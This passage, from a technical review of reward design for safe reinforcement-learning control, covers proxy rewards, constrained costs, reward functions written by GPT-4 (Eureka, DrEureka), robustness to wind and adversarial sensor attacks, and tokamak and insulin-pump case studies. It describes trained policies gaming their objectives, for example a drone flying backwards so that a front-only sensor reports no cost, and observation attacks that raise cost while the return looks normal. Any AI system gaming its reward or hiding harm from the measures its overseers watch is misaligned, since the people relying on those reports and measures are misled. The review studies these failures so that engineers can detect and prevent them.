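| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on different situations | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

The traffic task is again the merge with average speed as the proxy. The insulin task reverses the one from Pan and colleagues, with the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes saving money on insulin. In both tasks, the penalty on unusual situations improved on the base policy about 85% as much as training on the true reward did.

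Penalising a policy for choosing different actions from the base policy worked in traffic control but not in insulin dosing. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step. Each dose then looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in every problem.

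The method still needs an acceptable base policy, and it cannot find good behaviour that this policy never shows. It also needs a suitable penalty weight. The table reports each method at the weight that gave the best true reward, which a designer might not be able to measure. With the insulin penalty on situations, a quarter of the best weight gave a return of −93.3 and five times the best weight gave −113.3, both worse than the base policy.

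### Gaming a cost instead of a reward

Constrained methods, which put safety into a separate cost function with a limit, can correct a wrong weight in the reward. The blimp's designers, for example, could have limited its average altitude error to 5 metres and let a learned multiplier set the weight. But a cost function, like a reward, can omit a hazard or measure it badly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained methods only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints.

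Suppose a drone measures its distance to walls with a sensor that covers only the front, and the cost counts the steps on which this sensor reads less than 10 centimetres. The drone can fly backwards along a wall without adding to the cost. Because the records would show that the drone met its safety limit, the multiplier may fall to zero, so that training stops discouraging close flight altogether.

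An error of scope has the same effect. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The city would have the same problem if it instead limited congestion as a cost but still measured it only on highways. The robot arm that practised in generated video has a related weakness, because a movement that causes a collision would seem safe if the network that predicts contact missed the collision.

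A simpler failure occurs when the cost omits a hazard. If someone hangs a cable across the Caltech drone's arena, the drone has not been trained to avoid it, and a filter that covers only the simulated obstacles won't prevent a collision. Stating the limit in physical units makes such omissions easier to find, because an engineer can compare the reported number of violations with an independent count.

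### Overfitting a reward by hand

Designers usually develop rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A reward designed this way may work only with the algorithm and settings used to tune it.

Booth and colleagues tested reward functions in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They trained agents on 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents met the aim.

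The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One reward led to a total score of about 13,000 at 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm also changed the rankings. If researchers tune a reward for one algorithm and then use it to compare several, the tuning alone may favour that algorithm.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to design a reward and choose an algorithm for this task. Sixteen submitted rewards whose best policy failed in at least some layouts. Most had rated how good each condition seemed by itself, without considering how the points would add up. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither.

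The best policy under this ranking is to stay at the water and drink, even though the ranking looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even on a successful trip, the agent earns 0.3 points a step on the way there, then 1 point a step for about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty, and loses about 1 point a step on the way back. That comes to 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, compared with 0.3 a step for drinking.

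Twenty-two experts tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had overfitted by the study's measure, meaning that with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had rejected did much better than the one they submitted. This measure is rather harsh, since the experts chose their rewards for their own algorithms and settings. The task is also a grid world, so the figures may not carry over to continuous control. However, real controllers usually have more reward terms, which give designers more ways to make the same mistakes.

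### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over the trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, without its reward. Their method, Eureka, works in rounds:

1. The model writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. An ordinary algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A separate task score, such as the success rate, ranks the policies.
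4. The model receives the best reward, its task score and the values of each reward term during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Running five rounds from each of five fresh starts produces up to 400 candidate rewards per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. Starting from a human-written reward improved results further on the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried it. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

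A search over reward functions can only be as good as the task score it optimises. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, using a task score that did not include stability. They trained one policy on the reward with the best task score and another on a reward revised through a person's written comments. Most of 20 volunteers preferred the second policy, which ran a little slower but had a safer, more stable gait.

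Missing reward terms matter more on real robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors, so the search favours rewards that don't penalise high torque. Their extended method therefore adds safety instructions to the prompt. For a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second, they asked for smooth, steady movement, a level body 0.34 metres above the ground and legs that avoided their joint limits.

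The final reward was the product of five factors, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A height error of 10 centimetres reduced the reward as much as a speed error of half a metre per second, and exceeding any joint limit reduced it to zero. The reward had no torque term, so it limited strain on the motors only indirectly.

DrEureka also uses the language model to set the ranges for domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction during training. The table shows average results on a real five-metre track.

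| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | None | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| DrEureka, safety instructions | None | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| DrEureka, safety instructions | Chosen by the model, average of 16 versions | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |

The two rows without randomisation are the fairest test of the safety instructions, and adding the instructions there changed the result from standing still to walking. But each search ends with a single best reward, so some of the gap may be due to luck.

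People still supplied much of the safety knowledge. In a harder task, balancing the robot on a yoga ball, the prompt included a warning that torque values would be large and a recommended weight near 0.00001. A hazard that nobody mentions in the prompt or includes in the task score can still be missing from the reward. Both methods used GPT-4, which is far behind the models of 2026, so the success rates are of historical interest. A better model would probably write better rewards, but a more effective search would also be more likely to find gaps in the task score.

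### Detecting an exploit

Logging each reward term separately is easy and often reveals the cause of a problem. The total return can hide an exploit because one term may keep rising while another gets worse. Liu and colleagues found the blimp's problem by plotting its success, tracking and action rewards during a single flight. The same information helps to improve rewards. When Ma and colleagues removed the values of individual terms from Eureka's feedback, its average normalised score fell by 28.6%.

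Engineers cannot detect harm from a log of the reward terms if none of those terms measures it. They also need measures outside the reward, preferably in physical units, such as the blimp's altitude error in metres or the longest wait on the ramp. A proxy return that rises while one of these measures gets worse is a strong warning. But once engineers use a measure to choose between rewards, it becomes part of what they optimise, as the task score does in Eureka, so at least one measure is worth keeping out of the selection process.

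Engineers should watch the episodes with the highest returns especially closely, because training makes behaviour like theirs more common. Early in training, a random sample may miss an exploit that has succeeded only a few times, but sorting by return puts it near the top. Anyone who watched the best Riverraid episodes could have seen that the plane wasn't moving. Because behaviour can change suddenly, engineers should repeat the inspection whenever they enlarge the network, train for longer or give the policy finer control.

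Pan and colleagues also tried to automate detection by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen faulty policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the average difference in actions scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck but only 45% on the COVID task. A second detector, based on how much the difference varied during an episode, scored 88% on the COVID task but 57% on one version of the merging task. Each test included only 10 to 23 policies. These detectors respond to any unusual behaviour, including improvements, so someone still has to check what a flagged policy does.

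## What reward weights do when the system is disturbed

A reward without loopholes can still produce an unsafe controller if disturbances to the plant are stronger than those in training. Designers often respond by changing the reward weights. A system simple enough to solve by hand shows how much this can help.

### A drone in a corridor

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor, and x is its sideways distance from the centre line. The limit is |x| ≤ 1. At each step the controller shifts the drone by u and a gust shifts it by w, so

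x′ = x + u + w.

The gusts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The designer wants the drone to stay near the centre without large corrections, so the reward function subtracts x² + ρu² points per step. The weight ρ sets how heavily the correction u is penalized relative to the distance x from the centre.

If the future charge from position x, relative to the long-run average, is Px² plus a constant, the best correction minimises

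ρu² + P(x + u)² + Pσ².

The noise appears only in the last term, which does not depend on u, so the best correction is the same in light gusts and strong ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Kx, with K = P/(ρ + P). Putting this back into the equation for the future charge gives P² = P + ρ, and therefore

K = 1/P = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4ρ)).

The drone then follows x′ = (1 − K)x + w. The variance V of its position settles where V = (1 − K)²V + σ², which gives

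V = σ²/(1 − (1 − K)²).

The table shows the share of time the drone spends outside the limit. In the last column, a steady wind also pushes it 0.2 to one side at every step.

| Weight ρ | Gain K | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.3 with a steady push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1.3% | 6.2% | 16% |
| 20 | 1/5 | 4.6% | 13.4% | 50% |

A designer who chose ρ = 6 after measuring 1.3% violations at σ = 0.3 would get almost five times as many at σ = 0.4. Returning to 1.3% would mean cutting ρ to 0.14. At σ = 0.3, that weight would needlessly double the size of a typical correction and lower violations to 0.09%, far below what the designer asked for. At σ = 0.4, no weight can achieve 1%, because even a drone that cancels its whole error at every step is out of bounds 1.2% of the time. The penalty theorem does not help here, because it assumes a deterministic plant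 and these gusts have no maximum size.

A learned multiplier has the same weakness. Training would find the right ratio for the gusts in the simulator, but that ratio would stay fixed whatever gusts the drone flew in later.

The kind of disturbance matters as well as its size. A steady push d moves the drone's average position to d/K, so the drone moves especially far when its corrections are weak. At ρ = 20 the average position is exactly on the limit. A constant error in the position sensor moves the average position by the size of the error whatever the gain, so no reward weight can correct it.

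The quadratic penalty makes this example unusually simple because the best correction does not depend on σ. With a fixed penalty for each step outside, it would depend on σ. Under either penalty, the designer needs to know σ to predict the violation rate.

### Weights and disturbances tested separately

In *CycleRL*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle by steering while following commands for speed and heading. At each step, the controller earned 1 point for keeping the bicycle up, up to 3 for the right speed and up to 5 for the right heading. It lost points for large actions and abrupt changes of action. The researchers removed the reward terms one at a time to find out what each did. They counted an episode as balanced if the bicycle never leaned more than half a radian, about 29 degrees.

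| Reward | Episodes balanced | Heading error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.90% | 1.15° | 0.18 m/s |
| No survival bonus | 99.99% | 1.27° | 0.19 m/s |
| No speed term | 96.71% | 1.15° | 0.59 m/s |
| No heading term | 99.87% | 6.30° | 0.21 m/s |
| No penalty for large actions | 99.99% | 1.72° | 0.38 m/s |
| No penalty for abrupt changes | 99.87% | 2.29° | 0.55 m/s |

The survival bonus was the only term that directly rewarded staying upright, but it proved unnecessary. A fall ends the episode and forfeits up to eight points per step from the other two positive terms, which is probably enough to discourage falling.

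Liu and colleagues also multiplied each weight by factors from 0.1 to 5 while holding the others fixed. The original weights gave the best overall balance among the three measures. A heavier speed weight increased the heading error, and too small a penalty for abrupt changes made the bicycle less stable. As before, changing the survival weight had little effect.

In separate tests, the policy trained with the original weights stayed balanced in 96.4% of episodes with severe sensor noise, 90.8% when a tenth of the sensor data went missing, 85.9% on gravel and 76.6% over gentle steps. The steps lowered the rate by 23 percentage points, compared with three for the most damaging removal of a reward term. But the removals were tested on flat ground without sensor noise. A heavier penalty for abrupt steering might improve balance on gravel by preventing skids, or worsen it by slowing recovery.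 The results don't show which, because weights and disturbances were never varied together.

Studies that do vary both are rare. Most fill in a single row or column of a table like the corridor drone's:

- Al Tasim and Sun kept the reward weights identical in training and every evaluation. (They halved the weight on vertical error for a different type of flight, which spans hundreds of metres of altitude.)
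- *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains without process noise and then scales the noise up with the policy fixed. Noise in position broke the constraints sooner than noise in velocity.
- *Approximate constrained stochastic optimal control via parameterized input inference* (2025) does the reverse. With the noise fixed, it raises a barrier parameter that keeps a wheeled robot further from an obstacle. Violations in 50 simulations fell from 56 at a setting of 2 to 11 at 5, and to none at 10 or above.
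- *Safety Filtering While Training* varied two penalty weights but did not repeat the comparison at several disturbance levels.

This gap matters because a designer who tunes weights in a simulator needs to know whether their ranking will hold on the actual plant. Researchers could check this with a simple experiment, training a policy for each of several weights and testing each policy at every disturbance level, counting violations as well as return.

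### When a heavier weight makes control more fragile

In the corridor, a lower penalty on corrections always reduces violations if the model is right. If the motors move the drone g times as far as commanded, the drone follows x′ = (1 − gK)x + w, and its swings grow without limit once gK exceeds 2. With a gain K of 1/3, the drone stays stable with motors up to six times as strong as expected. With a gain of 8/9, which is needed for a 1.3% violation rate in the stronger gusts, the limit is only 2.25 times.

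That is still a comfortable margin, but it can vanish when the controller cannot observe the whole state. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) uses a well-known example by the control theorist John Doyle. The plant is unstable and has two state variables, and the controller gets a noisy measurement of only one. The best controller for the quadratic reward becomes unstable if the plant responds just 0.07% more strongly than the model predicts. A learned policy whose reward was 8% worse than the optimum tolerated an increase of 1.1%.

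Penalizing errors more heavily reduces these margins further. So does increasing the process noise during training, for example with stronger simulated gusts, which many engineers would expect to make a policy more robust. In this example, a designer who responded to failures with either change would make the controller more fragile. The stricter tokamak reward described earlier, which halved the error in simulation but not on the real device, may be a milder case of overly precise control.

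Venkataraman and Seiler recovered the margin without changing the reward, by multiplying each command during training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. As b rose from 0 to 0.4, the policies tolerated larger modelling errors but performed worse on the original reward. They found the same pattern in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

The corridor drone shows why the two changes to training differ. A gust adds the same uncertainty whatever the controller does, but an uncertain motor adds uncertainty in proportion to the command. If the random factor has variance v, the expression to minimise gains a term Pvu², which acts as an extra price on corrections. The gain becomes

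K = 2/(1 + v + √((1 + v)² + 4ρ)).

At ρ = 2 and b = 0.4, it falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 because the corridor drone already has a wide margin.

Rewarding entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's actions are, can build a safety margin into the objective. *Viability of Future Actions* adds an entropy reward to the task reward and subtracts a penalty for failure. Few actions are safe near the edge of the viability kernel, so a policy rewarded for varied actions does better further away. The failure penalty must be large enough to discourage unsafe actions, and even then the policy is safe only up to a small tolerance.

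A change in the plant can also spoil a guidance term. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that potential-based guidance may stop being harmless if the reward depends on the state and action but not on where the plant ends up. In the earlier three-metre flight, moving one metre closer earned 1.2 points of guidance. Suppose the drone receives these points for the command to move closer, even when a headwind holds it in place. It can then collect 1.2 points at every step, for a discounted total of 12 at γ = 0.9. A five-step detour out of the wind is worth only 9.56, including guidance, so the best policy is to push against the wind for ever. If the guidance depended on the drone's actual movement, pushing would earn 3 points in total and the detour would be better.

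### Training with random disturbances

Two small studies found little benefit from disturbing the plant during training, the obvious alternative to changing the reward weights. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, trained several algorithms to balance a pole on a sliding cart, using a quadratic reward with fixed weights like the corridor drone's. Glossop then disturbed the force on the pole, the command to the cart or the observations.

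White noise, which changes at random from step to step, usually lowered the return gradually. A sustained push had a much larger effect and often led to sudden failure, which is consistent with the d/K rule. An observation error lasting only two steps did no visible harm, even when very large.

Two of the algorithms, RARL and RAP, train against adversaries that try to destabilise the plant, which is meant to make them robust, but ordinary PPO had the highest return most often. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, likewise found that ordinary methods did about as well as methods designed for robustness. Policies were more robust to disturbances in actions than in observations or dynamics. PPO with a safety layer failed even without disturbances, because it had to limit both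 the cart's position and the pole's angle but could correct for only one limit at a time.

Glossop then trained PPO and RAP with different amounts of white noise. Policies trained without noise generally did best, even in noisy tests. Training with noise in the observations reduced the return to almost nothing, while training with forces on the pole improved it slightly at the highest levels. Extending PPO's training from one million steps to two million did not help.

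Glossop suggests that the network may have been too limited to learn both the plant and the noise. Another possible reason, suggested by the corridor drone example, is that random forces do not change the best gain when the reward is quadratic. A learner that trains with them therefore has nothing new to learn, and its data are noisier. This cannot explain the result for noisy observations, because observation noise does change how strongly a controller should react to each reading.

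Glossop averaged the return over each episode's length, so a policy that failed quickly sometimes scored better than one that struggled and recovered. None of these tests counted safety violations.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (Javeed and López Jiménez, 2023), a student project at Lund University, compared two policies for hovering a simulated Crazyflie. One was trained in calm air and the other with pushes that kept changing direction. The policy trained in calm air earned a higher reward under sideways pushes, and the two did about equally well under vertical ones. Training with stronger pushes did not converge.

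This is weak evidence about safety, because the reward measured only the drone's distance from the hovering point. Sideways wind even raised the reward, apparently because it carried the drone to its target faster. Javeed and López Jiménez also pushed a real Crazyflie by hand and saw it recover, but they did not compare the two policies in this test.

CycleRL seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its training varied the bicycle's mass, tyre friction, motor strength and sensor noise, along with the starting state and the commands. Without any of this variation, the heading error rose from 1.15 to 5.16 degrees. But this comparison again took place in ideal conditions, where the policy trained without variation balanced slightly more often, in 99.99% of episodes compared with 99.90%. On a real bicycle, the policy trained with full variation balanced in 95% of trials. No policy trained without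 variation was tested on the real bicycle, so the variation's contribution to robustness is plausible but unmeasured.

### Giving the policy an estimate of the wind

A policy that cannot detect the wind has to use the same compromise between safety and performance in all conditions. In *WAND*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a drone an estimate of the wind and a reward term that depends on it. A small network takes the last ten readings of the drone's thrust, attitude, acceleration and velocity, and estimates the acceleration that the wind is causing. A feedforward correction subtracts this estimate from the commanded acceleration. The policy also receives the estimate, so it can choose a different route.

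The wind term in the reward is

r_wind = −[a × max(0, 0.3a + 0.5 − d)]²,

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle in the direction of the push. If the wind accelerates the drone at 1 metre per second squared, the term requires a clearance of 0.8 metres, and at 3 it requires 1.4. With the weight of 2 that Tang and colleagues used, a drone with 0.8 metres of clearance loses nothing in the lighter wind and 6.5 points a step in the stronger one. For comparison, it earns one point a step for each metre per second of speed towards the goal. The weight stays fixed, but the margin it enforces grows with the wind.

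Tang and colleagues trained the policy in windy conditions with and without this reward term, and also varied the starting weights of the part of the network that processes the wind estimate. With random starting weights, adding the term brought no marked improvement over the feedforward correction. Starting that part at zero, so that it initially had no influence, did not help much without the term either. Late in training, using the zero start and the reward term together clearly increased the share of flights that reached the goal. Tang and colleagues suggest that starting at zero lets the policy take up the wind estimate gradually, while the reward term trains the policy to use it.

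The complete system beat the feedforward correction alone in all 12 windy simulation settings, by an average of 8.3 percentage points. In crosswinds of 7.5 metres per second, with a fixed set of obstacles, it succeeded in all 40 flights, while the correction alone succeeded in 12. In real flights among obstacles, with fans blowing, the complete system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the correction alone in 13, a difference that could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p-value about 0.13). These later tests compare complete systems, so they do not separate the effect of the reward term from that of the extra information. Tang and colleagues also did not try different weights on the wind term.

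In *BRACE*, Choi, Schmid and colleagues (2026) used a wind estimate but put no wind term in the reward. Their starting point is that no tracking controller can hold a route if the wind is faster than the drone can fly. Suppose a drone can fly at 2 metres per second and a wind of 2.75 metres per second pushes it towards a wall. Even at full power, it drifts towards the wall at 0.75 metres per second. If the barrier condition limits the closing speed in metres per second to twice the remaining distance in metres, no command satisfies it within 37.5 centimetres of the wall. No reward weight can change this, so the drone has to choose a route that avoids such places.

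In BRACE, a policy chooses a velocity twice a second, and a linear-quadratic controller, a larger version of the corridor drone's rule, steers the drone to match it. A filter estimates the wind by comparing the drone's predicted and actual motion. Choi and colleagues trained policies with and without this estimate in winds with a force of 10% to 50% of the drone's weight, then tested them in that full range and in a narrower one.

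| Map | Wind force, share of weight | Success without estimate | Success with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wind zones | 10–50% | 45.1% | 59.4% |
| Four wind zones | 20–40% | 61.8% | 81.1% |
| Corridor with two zones | 10–50% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| Corridor with two zones | 20–40% | 87.0% | 100.0% |

The estimate added 13 to 19 percentage points to the success rate with no change to the task reward. Narrowing the range of winds in the test added 17 to 36. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of disturbances tested. The table also shows each method's best training run, which makes the 100% in particular look too favorable, since the lower confidence bound for another run in that setting was 78.5%.

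In tests on a real Crazyflie, with virtual obstacles and wind from garden blowers, the policy with the estimate succeeded in 16 of 20 flights when the two wind zones blew in opposite directions, compared with 11 of 20 without it. When both zones blew the same way, the counts were 13 and 5. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

### Training against a worst-case adversary

Random wind rarely pushes a drone in the worst direction at the worst moment. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, trained a second policy to do exactly that. They define the safety value of a state as the smallest margin h the plant will ever have if the controller does its best to stay safe and the adversary does its worst. It satisfies

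V(x) = min{h(x), max over u of min over a of V(x′)},

where u is the control input and a the disturbance. States with V ≥ 0 form the robust invariant set, a version of the viability kernel that allows for the worst disturbance.

The first test used a vehicle that must keep its position and speed between −2 and 2. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1, and an adversary can push it at up to 0.5. At a speed of 1, the vehicle needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without an adversary, and 1 if the adversary pushes against the braking at full strength. The vehicle can stay within its limits from five sixths of the permitted combinations of position and speed without an adversary, and from two thirds with one. The safe sets that the algorithm learned closely matched the exact ones.

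A policy that always chose the safest action would stay as far as possible from every limit and neglect its task. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate task policy, which may take any action that keeps the safety value at zero or above. They enforce this condition with a learned multiplier.

The experiments used a cart that had to move to a target while keeping its pole nearly upright, and a simulated drone that had to follow a circle between two heights. An adversary could push half as hard as the controller. By the end of training, the task policy committed no violations against the adversary, while two constrained methods trained without disturbances violated the limits substantially. Without an adversary, all three methods earned similar returns.

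The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it was tested against the same adversary it had trained against. The other two methods trained without any disturbances, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of training against an adversary from the benefit of learning the safe set. There were also many violations during training, and Li and colleagues recommend training only in simulators.

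### False observations

An adversary can also falsify the policy's observations without disturbing the plant. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* why constrained policies are especially vulnerable. They call a problem tempting if some unsafe policy earns more than the best safe one. In such a problem, the best safe policy has no margin for errors because it uses up its whole cost limit on average, like the drone that took the gap beside a wall on some flights.

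An attacker could therefore choose the false observation that makes the policy earn the most reward. Any return above that of the best safe policy must come from breaking the safety limit, but an operator who monitors only the return will see nothing wrong.

Liu, Guo and colleagues used a PID multiplier to train simulated robots on two tasks: running between boundaries under a speed limit, and circling inside a restricted area. The attack could change each observed value by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The table shows the average cost per episode under the reward-raising attack for three kinds of training, and how much training against the attack reduced return when there was no attack.

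| Task | Ordinary training | Random observation noise | Training against the attack | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 184 | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, running | 79 | 33 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, running | 121 | 81 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circling | 89 | 95 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone, circling | 20 | 23 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant, circling | 81 | 55 | 3.0 | 34% |

Without an attack, the ordinary policies had costs between 0 and 4.6. The attack on the running car raised its return from 561 to 625, which looked like an improvement, but it also raised its cost from 0.16 to 184.

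All three kinds of training used the same task and the same constrained algorithm, so the differences come from the conditions during training. Random noise of the same size was a poor substitute for a deliberate attack. Liu, Guo and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the training objective for reacting differently to true and false observations. It reduced the cost under attack on the car and drone running tasks and made almost no difference on the other four tasks.

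Training against the attack works, but it reduces the return by up to half. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely such errors are. Ordinary sensor faults aren't designed to cause accidents, and on most tasks random false observations did much less damage than the strongest attacks.

A real attacker may not need the access to the policy that the 2022 attacks required. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who builds models from recordings of safe behaviour, which was enough to cause violations in an unfamiliar controller. The paper also warns against judging an attack by total cost alone, because an attack that ends the episode early leaves less time for violations to accumulate, so the total can fall even though the damage is worse. This may be why the circling drone has the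 lowest cost under ordinary training in the table, since the attack cut its return from 707 to 122.

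## Two cases: fusion plasma and insulin delivery

Controllers for fusion plasmas and insulin pumps involve the same trade-off between safety and performance as the drone controllers, with more at stake. Higher pressure increases a plasma's fusion power but can make the plasma unstable. Insulin lowers blood glucose, but too much can lower it to a fatal level.

### Tearing in a fusion plasma

A tokamak, such as the TCV device described earlier, has a ring-shaped magnetic field whose lines lie on nested surfaces. On some of these surfaces, the lines close on themselves after a few turns around the ring. There, electrical resistance in the plasma can let the lines break and reconnect, forming loops called magnetic islands. When the islands grow, the plasma has a tearing instability. It loses energy and may collapse, which physicists call a disruption. Even a few disruptions could permanently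 damage the inner surfaces of ITER, a large international tokamak under construction.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies to prevent tearing in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The policy observes how density, temperature, rotation, pressure and the twist of the magnetic field vary across the plasma. It then sets the total power of the heating beams and adjusts the shape of the plasma's cross-section. Training took place on a neural network fitted to past experiments, which predicts the pressure and the risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward is

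R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

Here β_N is the normalised plasma pressure, T is the predicted tearing risk, between 0 and 1, and k is a threshold fixed before training. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2, the reward is 2 at a risk of 0.49 and −0.01 at a risk of 0.51. Most of that drop is the loss of the pressure reward. Below the threshold the reward depends only on pressure, and above it the policy can gain only by reducing the risk, so k works more like a limit than a weight.

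Seo and colleagues tested three thresholds on DIII-D, with one discharge (a single run of the machine) for each.

| Threshold k | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Kept the risk below 0.2 until 5 seconds, often at minimum beam power | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| 0.5 | Kept the risk just below 0.5 | Lasted to the planned end, and pressure recovered |
| 0.7 | Raised pressure harder at first, then stayed at a risk of about 0.7 | Lasted to the planned end |

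The most cautious setting failed. The prediction network could identify the coming instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy called for less beam power. But the power was already at a lower bound that the experimenters had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. Training had not included this bound, so the policy had learned to rely on power cuts that were unavailable in the experiment. A policy trained with the bound might have acted earlier or relied more on changing the plasma's shape, but Seo and colleagues did not test one.

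Three discharges are too few to establish that 0.5 is the best threshold, or even that 0.2 usually fails. Seo and colleagues argue that each discharge is more informative than a conventional one because it contains many control decisions. Those decisions help show whether a policy follows its threshold. But decisions within one discharge share plasma and machine conditions, so they are not independent tests of how often the plasma survives.

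The case for using a learned controller at all is somewhat stronger. Conventional control at a pressure of 2.3 led to tearing at 2.6 seconds and a disruption at 3.1 seconds. At a pressure of 1.7 it kept the plasma stable, but the policy with k = 0.5 achieved more pressure over the whole discharge. All but one of the discharges before the learned controllers took over ended in disruption, while two did afterwards. One of those two was the discharge with k = 0.2, and in the other the machine lost control of the plasma current for an unrelated reason. However, this comparison is too favourable to the learned controllers, because the earlier group includes discharges in which tearing began before the learned controller started.

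Seo and colleagues also checked the policy's choices on 1,000 recorded plasma states. The policy reduced the predicted risk in 98.6% of the unstable cases and raised the predicted pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. These figures show that the policy learned to do what its reward encouraged, but they depend on the prediction network's accuracy. A 10% error in measured density alone changes the estimated risk by about 20%.

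### Follow-up experiments on DIII-D

*Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, describes a second controller that uses a risk threshold outside the reward. Microwave beams normally drive electric current in the outer part of the plasma. When the predicted probability of tearing crosses the threshold, a rule redirects the beams to the surface where tearing is expected. The controlled discharge avoided tearing and kept a higher pressure than one without this control. Operators can change such a threshold without retraining a policy, an advantage over k. The paper adds no discharges to the comparison of k values.

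*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) presents shared software for running several learned controllers, including a reinforcement learning controller for a different type of plasma. Its lower-level software may reject beam power requests that break configured limits. This protects the machine, but a policy trained without those limits could repeat the failure seen at k = 0.2.

Counting disruptions also misses smaller failures. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) analyses DIII-D discharges from experiments in which a method used earlier results to choose the next settings. One discharge lost considerable pressure to tearing, another lost only a little, a third began tearing just before the planned shutdown, and a fourth had no tearing. Research on learned control has also moved beyond tearing. *Offline Reinforcement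 Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), for example, included an experiment on DIII-D.

### Low glucose and unexpected meals

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas automates their treatment. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it under the skin. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

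High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, mostly over years. Low glucose can cause confusion, seizures, coma or death within hours. The controller can stop the pump but cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the patient usually has to eat something to recover.

Meals are the main disturbance. They raise glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it, so a controller that waits for glucose to rise acts late and may then give too much insulin. Hybrid systems ask patients to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrates, but *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) notes that adults misjudge carbohydrates by about 20% on average. A fully automatic system has to infer meals from the glucose readings.

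### How rewards compare high and low glucose

There is no standard reward for this task, as *GUIDE* (2026) notes. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, subtract a risk score that depends on the glucose level b:

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]².

(The paper prints a slightly different constant and places the brackets differently, but this version gives the values the paper states.) A reading of 70 has a risk of 25, the same as a reading of 280, and a reading of 50 has about the same risk as one of 400. By contrast, one of the rewards in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) is −(b − 125)⁴, which gives 70 and 180 the same penalty because both are 55 away from the target.

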